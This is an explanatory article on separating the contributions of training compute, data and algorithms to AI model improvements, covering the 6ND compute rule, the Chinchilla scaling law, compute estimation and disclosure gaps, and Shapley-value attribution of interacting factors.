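# Separating the contributions of compute, data and algorithms to AI performance gains

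## Compute, data and algorithms, and why attribution starts with compute

AI models have improved because developers train them with more computation, on more and better data, and with better methods. Attribution research aims to measure how much each of these has contributed. This is hard mainly because the models people most want to compare usually differ in all three, since developers tend to change them together.

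### What happens in training

Most of the research concerns language models, which predict text. A language model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

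The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so a model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Losses on different texts are not comparable, because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others.

Developers train models in stages. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the International AI Safety Report that during pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model, either with further training on selected examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. The formulas below describe only pretraining, which is a limitation because Bengio and colleagues also find that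 recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

### The three factors and the one that is easy to count

The usual statement of the three factors comes from OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which most people call "AI and Compute". It named algorithmic innovation, data and compute as the drivers of AI. OpenAI wrote that the first two are "difficult to track, but compute is unusually quantifiable". It defined compute as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a single model, because this number was more likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are than the speed of one chip or the size of a data center.

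Compute is quantifiable because anyone who knows a model's design and how much data it processed can calculate the number of operations. OpenAI did this for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, then made a second estimate from the number of graphics cards and the days they ran. The two estimates differed by about 7 percent. Better training methods have no such natural unit. Compute is also physical, while data, algorithms and trained models are intangible and easy to share. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses this difference in its case for regulating compute.

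Two years after the OpenAI post, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) listed the same three factors but described algorithmic progress as having been harder to quantify than either compute or data. The post had grouped data with algorithms as hard to measure. Both groupings are defensible, because the amount of data is easy to count but its quality is hard to measure.

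For a language model the count of operations reduces to a short product. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token when the model makes its prediction, which is 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, another 4. That gives

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists it at 3.14 × 10²³. The rule also survives a more careful comparison. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations component by component for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion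 parameters, and their totals came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

Training compute (C) depends on the number of training tokens (D), so training on more tokens uses more compute. If a study attributes the full effect of a rise in C to compute, that already includes the effect of more text. "Data" as a separate factor then covers only which text the developer chose and how clean it was.

### The scaling law

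To say what extra compute should have bought, researchers need a formula that links it to performance. Hoffmann and colleagues, at Google's lab DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

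These constants hold for one way of training on one collection of text, and a better architecture or cleaner data would change them. So the formula loosely represents all three factors. Compute enters through N and D, while algorithms and data quality enter through the constants.

The constants are also less certain than their reported precision implies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, re-estimated the formula from 240 data points and found β to be 0.366, against 0.285 in the original. With the new value, doubling the tokens removes about 22 percent of the data penalty, rather than about 18 percent. The form of the equation is open to revision too. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a variant that predicts losses more accurately in most of its tests. In one test of far extrapolation, its error was about a sixth of the older formula's, and in another the errors were nearly equal.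 These errors carry over into any estimate of how much improvement scale should have delivered, and they grow as the models being assessed get further from those used to fit the law.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is a well-known case of a model improving by getting bigger. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes the two as "functionally similar" and reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. Parameters rose about 117-fold and text about 14-fold. By the 6ND rule, the operations needed for each token also rose about 117-fold, and any increase in the number of tokens would raise total compute further.

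GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt far better than GPT-2 could. We can't tell from this one comparison how much of the improvement came from the parameters, how much from the training text, and how much from whatever else OpenAI had learned in between, because several causes changed at once.

To estimate how much of GPT-3's performance comes from scale, a researcher can train small models in the GPT-2 style, fit a curve of performance against compute, and extend it to the amount GPT-3 used. If GPT-3 performs as well as the curve predicts, scale is enough to explain its performance. If it performs better, something else contributed, and the gap gives a rough estimate of how much. Without GPT-3's compute figure, the researcher can't tell which point on the curve to compare it with.

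The GPT-3 family allows a cleaner comparison. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Their training compute ranges from 2.25 × 10²⁰ to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of about 1,400, while the method barely changes (the larger models use bigger batches and lower learning rates). Performance differences within the family therefore come from scale. Successive generations of released models are almost never this closely matched in data and method.

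### Gopher and Chinchilla

For a few years, parameter count nearly worked as a stand-in for compute. Most large models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, partly because an influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. When the number of tokens (D) is roughly constant, compute (C) rises and falls with the number of parameters (N).

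Hoffmann and colleagues' fits implied that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute grows, and that DeepMind's existing model Gopher was far too large for its compute budget. So they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
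| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Training compute by 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Parameter penalty, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss the formula predicts | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

The two penalty rows show why the smaller model should reach a lower loss. Shrinking the model raises the loss by about 0.03, while the additional text lowers it by almost 0.09. On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four.

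In the compute row, the rule of thumb gives Chinchilla 17 percent more compute than Gopher, but some of that difference comes from rounding. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which uses slightly different token counts, puts the two within about 3 percent of each other. Gopher's own total ranges from 5.0 to 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP depending on the counting method, so compute estimates are uncertain even for a thoroughly documented model. Even if the 17 percent difference were real, the extra compute, spread evenly over Gopher's parameters and tokens, would account for only about an eighth of the predicted difference in loss.

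Megatron-Turing NLG, another model of that period, is a clearer example of the point about parameters. It has 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, so by 6ND it used nearly 50% more compute than Chinchilla. It still scored slightly lower on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test (76.6% against 77.4%), and HellaSwag, a common-sense test (80.2% against 80.8%).

The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is imperfect. For Chinchilla, DeepMind also switched to a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters), modified the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, and slightly changed the mix of data sources. Chinchilla was trained on more text, which raises the chance that its training data included some test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the pure text-prediction results than on MMLU and BIG-bench. They also had only these two comparable runs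 at that scale. These problems look too small to overturn the result, but the 7.6-point gain on MMLU should not be attributed entirely to the allocation of compute.

Parameter count has since become an even poorer guide. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a developer who expects heavy use may care more about running costs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many developers now deliberately train small models far past this ratio. As a result, one model can take many times more compute to train than another of the same size.

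### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Chinchilla's advantage could be credited to data, because the model was trained on more text, or to algorithms, because the decision to use the compute budget that way came from research on training methods. Researchers most often avoid this choice by estimating only how much compute the improvement saved.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, defines software progress in its newsletter *Gradient Updates* as anything that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, whether through better algorithms or better data. The compute-equivalent gain (the newsletter's term is "compute efficiency gain") is the factor by which compute would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by that factor.

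Suppose an old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of performance, and a new method reaches it with 1 × 10²⁴. The compute-equivalent gain is 3. If the developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method, effective compute is 15 × 10²⁴, because the old method would have needed that much to match the resulting performance. Compared with a model that used the old method and 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, effective compute has risen 15-fold, with a factor of 5 from actual compute and a factor of 3 from software.

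The example assumes that the gain measured at 10²⁴ FLOP still holds at 5 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI draws this as two parallel lines on a graph of capability against compute and warns that the picture is oversimplified. If an innovation's benefit depends on scale, the lines spread apart or converge, and the gain differs at each compute budget. Bengio and colleagues also point out that better algorithms sometimes make qualitatively new capabilities possible. The measure fails for these because no finite increase in compute would have let the old method reach them.

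### What compute does not explain

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that the actual compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI elsewhere gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year. OpenAI's 2018 post had found roughly 10 times a year, so growth has slowed. Training datasets also grew, by an average of 2.5 times a year according to Bengio and colleagues.

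On that trend, a frontier model is trained with about five times the compute of its predecessor from a year before, and should perform better for that reason alone. But explaining a particular model's gains requires a figure for the compute used to train it. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-5, which outperforms the earlier GPT-4.5 on several benchmarks although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. If so, assuming the usual fivefold growth would lead someone to credit compute with an improvement that had other causes.

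Many estimates of "algorithmic progress" are remainders of this kind. Economists have long used the same method in growth accounting, where they measure how much labor and capital an economy uses, work out how much growth those inputs can explain, and call the rest productivity growth. Bachler and two colleagues at Our World in Data make a similar comparison with the Industrial Revolution in *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026). People at the time could not judge how far growth would go without knowing whether it came from more workers and longer hours, which run out, or from machines and methods that let each worker produce more.

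Software progress is estimated as what remains after other contributions are removed, so it absorbs any errors in estimating them. In the earlier example, performance implies a 15-fold rise in effective compute. If actual compute rose 5-fold, software contributed a factor of 3. If it rose 10-fold, software contributed a factor of 1.5, and if it rose 15-fold, software contributed nothing. Bachler notes that outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more when developers disclose nothing about a model, an error much larger than a 3-fold software gain.

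The rapid growth in OpenAI's compute data was usually read as a reason to expect very capable systems soon. Garfinkel objected early on, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, that the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. One way to see this is that the more compute a given set of achievements took, the less of the progress can be attributed to better methods.

The remainder is also a mixture. It can include a better optimizer, cleaner text, training on another model's outputs, uncounted post-training compute, or a developer's efforts to do well on the benchmark in question. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that better data may account for most of it, and that "algorithmic progress" is therefore probably a bit of a misnomer. Subtracting compute shows how large the remainder is, but doesn't separate its parts. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* urges researchers to report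 compute consistently, because this would show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from novel algorithms. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) found that, in December 2026, almost none of the past year's leading models had even a rough public estimate of their compute.

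## What can be measured of each factor, and what is missing

### Two ways to estimate compute

When a developer doesn't publish a compute figure, outsiders can estimate it from the model's design or from the hardware that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both methods, because the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

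The design-based method is the 6ND rule. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission takes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so N should count only the parameters active for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters and 40 billion are active, using the full count overstates compute 15-fold. The rule also omits the work of relating each token to the others in a passage. This work grows with the length of the passage, but leaving it out usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the rule, about 6 percent below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

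The hardware-based method is

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could perform in theory. Utilization is the fraction it achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The European Commission applies this to a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 50 percent:

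370,000 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Utilization is often the least certain input. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent. Using Erben and colleagues' figures, estimates from the same chip-hours range from 2.6 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate also depends on the number format, because chips run roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

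Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two. The Commission's H100 example looks like an exception. Its model has only 1 billion parameters, so by the 6ND rule it would have needed about 110 trillion tokens to use 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Perhaps the chips ran far below 50 percent utilization, or the reported hours included other work. Either way, an estimate from one method alone could be off by more than a factor of two.

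Epoch AI attaches a 90 percent range to each of its estimates. The range is a factor of 3 in either direction when the developer reported the details or left little to guess, a factor of 10 when the estimate needed a more doubtful assumption, and a factor of 31 when it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges. GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate comes from secondhand reports about hardware and training time.

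To attribute a performance gain, we need the ratio between two models' compute, which is less certain than either estimate alone. If both estimates are good to a factor of 3 and their errors are independent, the ratio is good to a factor of about 4.7. For two estimates in the middle group, each good to a factor of 10, the ratio is good only to a factor of about 26. Comparing a single pair of models can therefore rarely establish a threefold software gain, even when both are fairly well documented.

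A third method estimates compute for models with almost no published details. Epoch AI fits curves of benchmark scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to infer the undocumented model's compute from its scores. These estimates are useless for attribution because they assume that the undocumented model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the others, and that efficiency is what an attribution study is meant to measure. Epoch AI tells users to leave them out of any study of benchmarks and compute.

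Anyone who reuses published compute figures has to check how they were obtained and whether they are labeled correctly. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding scaling laws, draws on 30 catalogues of results. Twelve calculate compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other 18 use a stored column, which may also hold an estimate. In one catalogue, the column labeled as FLOP contained the parameter count.

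### What developers stopped disclosing

Both usable methods rely on facts that developers increasingly withhold. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders can't apply 6ND without the parameter count and dataset size, and they have to guess the training time to use the hardware method.

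Missing figures can also create false trends. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates the real growth, since several of the largest models are absent from the data. Developers also released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so outsiders can't rerun the training of those models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of that fall may come from the index adding several companies and replacing more than half of its indicators. Changes at individual companies are easier to interpret. AI21 Labs reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 and gave no figure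 in 2025. Meta, once a fairly open developer, published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

### What the usual count leaves out

Even a developer that reports compute may report only part of it. People commonly count the operations needed to train the final version of a system, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. Ignoring everything after pretraining is no longer safe, because so much of the improvement now comes from post-training. It seemed reasonable in 2024, when *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the Commission study, argued that fine-tuning used so little compute that including it would barely change the total. Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to work out even a growth trend.

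The usual estimate of training compute, 6ND, can be much too low for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task and learns from some or all of them. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the model writes 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best 10, it writes ten tokens for every one it trains on, which takes 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter. Applying 6ND to the training tokens alone would miss the 20 operations used for writing, more than three quarters of the total.

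If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic text and keeps only the best, the European Commission says the developer should count the compute used for all 100, unless the synthetic data is publicly accessible. But its guidelines leave out failed data experiments, exploratory research, the training of reward models (which grade outputs during reinforcement learning) and the training of any larger model used for distillation. Erben and colleagues would also leave out abandoned runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that such exclusions let developers understate the resources used to build a model. It recommends that developers count everything upstream of the final system and itemize it by activity.

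These rules are for regulators, but researchers who study attribution have their own reasons to prefer an itemized count. Exploratory runs don't train the released model, but developers use them to find better methods. If the count leaves these runs out, their results look like algorithmic progress that required no compute. If it includes them in a single total, the model looks less efficient to train than it is. Separate entries let a researcher see how much compute went into finding better methods and how much went into training the model.

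Some academic groups already publish accounts like this. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 61,000 hours on H100 chips, 48,000 for the original study and 13,000 for later additions. Failed runs, tuning and pilots took about 1,000 of the original hours. Generating tasks and environments took another 3,500 hours, plus about $2,800 in fees for other companies' models. The compute behind those fees is missing from even this careful account, because a customer knows the price of a query but not how many operations it took.

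### Why counting tokens is not enough

The D in 6ND is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. One model in the European Commission's annex trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is 10 trillion. This is the right count for estimating compute, because the hundredth pass takes as much compute as the first, but it indicates little about how much the model could learn.

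Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the data penalty for this model would be about 0.09 if repeated tokens were as good as new ones, and about 0.39 if they were worthless. That gap of 0.3 is several times the difference the law predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. Muennighoff and colleagues tested repetition directly in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that up to about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as new text, but the benefit of further passes shrank and eventually disappeared. At 164 passes, a model is far into the range where the token count overstates the contribution of data.

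Repetition of training data will matter more if developers run short of new text, which Epoch AI, in one set of projections cited by Stanford HAI, estimates will happen between 2026 and 2032. A useful record would therefore give the number of unique tokens and the number of passes over each source. Developers often repeat good sources more than poor ones, and a single average would hide that difference.

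Quality is harder to measure because it has no unit. Wan and colleagues ask companies about the sources, languages and subject areas of their data and how they processed it, but the answers describe a dataset without measuring how good it is. Measuring that requires training a model on the data, and the result can depend on when in training the model is tested. According to Stanford HAI, mixing synthetic with real text sometimes speeds up pretraining by a factor of 5 to 10, yet the finished model is no better than one trained on real text alone. The same data could therefore provide a large compute-equivalent gain at a modest level of performance and none at the highest level.

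OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* credits this to pruning, deduplication and curation of the training data "alone". The comparison doesn't show that, because the two models come from different developers and also differ in architecture and post-training, and their parameter counts don't show how much compute each one took. A fair test would compare OLMo with the same model trained on the text as it was before curation.

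The mixture of sources also matters. Adding more computer code to the training data may improve a model's programming but do little for its knowledge of history, so whether the new mixture is better depends on the test. The training data may also include the test questions or close copies of them, which can raise a model's score without making it more capable in general. A study that subtracts the effect of compute will then count the extra points as software progress. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluations.

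Loss can be measured without exam questions, but it is also hard to compare across models. Developers usually measure it on text held back from their own collection, and losses on different texts are not comparable. Testing two models on the same third text fixes this, but it favors the model whose training data is more like that text.

Losses per token are also not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 per token and its tokens average 4 characters, while model B has a loss of 2.3 and its tokens average 5. Per character, A's loss is 0.50 and B's is 0.46, so B is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each model's loss by its average token length, but they have no such correction for the mismatch between training collections.

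### Algorithms have no unit

Computer scientists can compare two sorting algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the length of the list. Neural networks are too complicated for that kind of analysis, so researchers fall back on the compute-equivalent gain. The informal essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* shows how much this measure depends on the result researchers choose to match.

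Whether progress looks gradual or sudden depends partly on what is measured. Language models have improved at a fairly steady rate at predicting text. The length of text they can take in at once grew slowly until around 2022, then rose sharply after researchers introduced FlashAttention, a more efficient way of computing how tokens relate to each other.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the level of performance chosen. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reproduces a result from Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study of image recognition, in which the time for the required compute to halve varied by about a factor of ten depending on the accuracy threshold. Averaging over thresholds with a statistical model removes the arbitrary choice, but it requires a lot of data and assumes that the scaling law has a particular form.

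The measured gain from a new method can even depend on which method's score is the target. Suppose an old method needs 30 units of compute to reach a modest score and 10,000 to reach a high one, while a new method needs 10 and 1,000. The old method needs 10 times as much compute to match the new method's high score, but the new method needs only a third as much to match the old method's modest score. Both figures are correct, but people often treat them as interchangeable.

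Scale is a practical problem too, because researchers mostly test ideas on small models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, though it became very important later. A claim that a method is "three times as efficient" is incomplete without the task, the level of performance and the amount of compute.

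### When an algorithm changes the data

Some improvements are hard to classify as either data or algorithms. For example, a filtering classifier is a small model that scores web pages so that the developer can remove the bad ones. It is an algorithm, but it only changes the training data.

A workable rule is to classify an improvement by what another developer would need to get its benefit. Filtering counts as data because they could train an old model on the filtered text with old code. A new optimizer counts as an algorithm because it works on any text, and so does a tokenizer, even though it changes the token count. Erben and colleagues reason similarly about synthetic data, noting that its value transfers easily from one training run to another.

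Running the filter also uses compute, but not much. A classifier with 100 million parameters would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP to process 100 trillion tokens, which is 0.2 percent of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run.

Reinforcement learning has to be divided among data, algorithms and compute. The tasks and automatic graders count as data because another developer could reuse them. The rule for updating the model is an algorithm. The attempts at the tasks are specific to the model that generated them, and the processing used to generate them counts as compute.

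The rule is a convention, and other people draw the line elsewhere. Someone who wants to know what AI researchers achieve with their time might reasonably classify a clever data filter under algorithms. Epoch AI avoids the question by counting both data filtering and rotary embeddings (a way of encoding the position of each token) as software innovations. Studies may classify filtering and synthetic text differently, which is worth checking before comparing their estimates of how much data contributed.

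### The records a full attribution would need

Even good records of released models would not show how other combinations of the factors would have performed. Finding out requires training the old recipe (the architecture and training method) on the new data, and the new recipe on the old data. If the old recipe does nearly as well as the new one when both use the new data, most of the software gain came from data. Repeating the experiment at several scales would show whether the answer changes with compute.

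Each combination also needs more than one run. Training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the data in random order, so two runs of the same recipe end up slightly different. Researchers vary the "seed" that generates this randomness to see how large the differences are. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* used three seeds for each of the 108 settings in its main experiments, and the 324 runs took about 32,000 chip-hours. That is feasible for small models, but the largest training runs usually take two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, and few developers would repeat one to measure this variation.

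| Record | What it would help to establish | Public today? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for each training stage | Whether extra compute went to pretraining or post-training | Partly: estimates of pretraining for many models, little on post-training |
| Compute for data generation, failed runs and exploration | What it cost to find and apply the method | Rarely: a few research papers itemize it |
| Data sources, mixture and filtering | What changed in the data | Partly: a few companies disclose far more than the rest |
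| Unique tokens and passes over each source | How much of the text was new | Partly: for some open models |
| Overlap with test questions | How far scores reflect general ability | No: Wan and colleagues found no adequate disclosure |
| Scaling curves for each recipe | How the gain varies with compute | Partly: for older and research models |
| Old recipe on new data, and new recipe on old data | Whether the gain follows the data or the recipe | Rarely: in experiments far below frontier scale |
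| Repeated seeds | Whether a small gain is larger than chance variation | Partly: in small experiments |

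## How to divide a gain among factors that interact

Even a developer with perfect records, including results for the old method at the new compute budget, might find no single answer to how much of a gain came from compute. Compute and methods interact, because a better method can make extra compute more valuable.

### One gain, two answers

Suppose a developer has an old and a new training method and can train each with little compute or with much. In this invented example, the four resulting models get these scores on a 100-point test:

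| | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 55 |
| New method | 45 | 75 |

The developer's previous model used the old method with little compute and scored 40. Its latest model uses the new method with a lot of compute and scores 75, so the gain to divide is 35 points.

If we add the compute first, the score rises from 40 to 55, so compute gets 15 points and the new method gets the remaining 20. If we add the new method first, the score rises from 40 to 45, so the method gets 5 points and compute gets 30. Compute's share of the gain is 43 percent in one order and 86 percent in the other, although we know all four scores exactly.

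More compute alone adds 15 points and the new method alone adds 5, for a total of 20, but together they add 35. The answers differ because whichever change comes second gets credit for the extra 15 points. Growth accounting puts compute first and credits software with whatever compute doesn't explain, so the extra points go to software.

Researchers can also run an ablation, which removes one component at a time from the finished model. Without the extra compute, the model would lose 30 points. Without the new method, it would lose 20. These losses add up to 50 points, more than the whole gain.

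Real measurements show a similar effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) separately measured the compute-equivalent gains from a series of architecture and training changes. Multiplying these gains gave 21.7×, but the changes together gave only 7.9×.

### What Shapley averaging settles

A common way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. In the example there are two orders:

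compute: (15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5 points

method: (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 points

Compute therefore gets 64 percent of the gain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used this approach to divide progress in image recognition among compute, data and algorithms. Three factors can be arranged in six orders, so each factor's share is the average of its contributions across those six orders.

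The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a gain that has all four of the following properties. The credits add up to the whole gain, unlike the losses from removing one component at a time. Two factors that have the same effect in every combination get the same credit. A factor that never has an effect gets none. If the final score is the average of two tests, each factor's credit is the average of its credits on the two tests.

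The four scores don't determine how to divide the 15 points that compute and the new method produce only together. Shapley averaging gives half to each. We could instead divide these points in proportion to what each change achieves alone, which is 15 points for compute and 5 for the method. Compute would then get 26.25 points in total and the method 8.75. These also add up to 35, but this division lacks some of the other properties of Shapley averaging.

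The result also depends on how finely we divide the factors. More compute usually means both more parameters and more training tokens, which a researcher might count separately. Suppose the extra 15 points appear only when the new method has both. Parameters, tokens and the method then get 5 points each, so compute's share of the 15 rises from 7.5 to 10. Compute's total rises from 22.5 to 25 and the method's falls from 12.5 to 10, although no model has changed. This matters when comparing studies, because they divide the factors differently. Erdil and Besiroglu use three factors, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses four: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data.

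Shapley values also require a result for every combination of factors. Two factors require four results, three require eight and ten require 1,024. Developers rarely train the old method at the new scale, so researchers who study released models fill in the missing results with a fitted formula. If the formula is wrong for those combinations, averaging over the orders won't correct the error.

### Score, loss and compute as measuring scales

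So far the gain has been a number of points on a test. We could also measure how far the loss fell, or how much compute the old method would have needed to do as well. Suppose the four models have the following results, with compute in units of the smaller budget:

| | Score | Loss | Compute the old method would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, little compute | 40 | 3.00 | 1 |
| New method, little compute | 45 | 2.82 | 2.5 |
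| Old method, much compute | 55 | 2.60 | 10 |
| New method, much compute | 75 | 2.40 | 50 |
| **Compute's share of the gain** | | | |
| Compute first | 43% | 67% | 59% |
| Method first | 86% | 70% | 77% |
| Shapley average | 64% | 68% | 68% |

The shares in the last column use logarithms because compute and software gains multiply. The developer used 10 times as much compute, and the new method contributed another factor of 5 at that scale, for a combined factor of 50. Compute's share is therefore log 10 / log 50, or 59 percent.

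If compute comes first, it contributes less than the method to the score but more to the fall in loss and the rise in effective compute. The ranking changes because the scales give more weight to different parts of the same improvement. The method's later step looks small in loss because loss falls more slowly as it approaches its floor, but it looks large in the score because the test happens to be most sensitive between 55 and 75.

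Shapley averaging removes some of this problem. With two factors, the difference between their Shapley values always equals the difference between what each achieves alone (here, 22.5 − 12.5 = 15 − 5). A new scale that keeps the models in the same order can't change which factor achieves more alone, so it can't change which has the larger Shapley value. It can still change the factors' shares of the gain, and with three or more factors it can also change their ranking.

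Erdil and Besiroglu tested how much the scale mattered in their data by repeating their analysis with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correctly to incorrectly classified images. No factor's share moved by more than 2.5 percentage points. Switching between those two scales therefore made little difference, but both measure accuracy on the same test, and effective compute could give a different split.

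*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that between 2014 and 2023, compute grew about a million-fold and better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 22,000. Compute therefore accounts for about 58 percent of the growth in log effective compute. The paper's Shapley analysis instead measures improvement in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and attributes 60 to 95 percent of it to scaling. The results differ partly because of these scales and partly because the 58 percent describes a trend across the field, while the Shapley figures compare particular pairs of models.

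*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no scale measures capability itself. A higher score is evidence that a model is better, but the size of the difference doesn't show how much better. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be odd to call them 50 percent better.

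The same objection applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by merging many benchmark scores into one scale. The index assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its capability rises. On a typical curve, going from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit of capability and going from 50 to 88 percent counts as two, but those distances come from the assumed shape. According to the essay, another reasonable curve would leave the broad picture much the same. Its larger concern is that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the spacing of the index partly reflects their choices.

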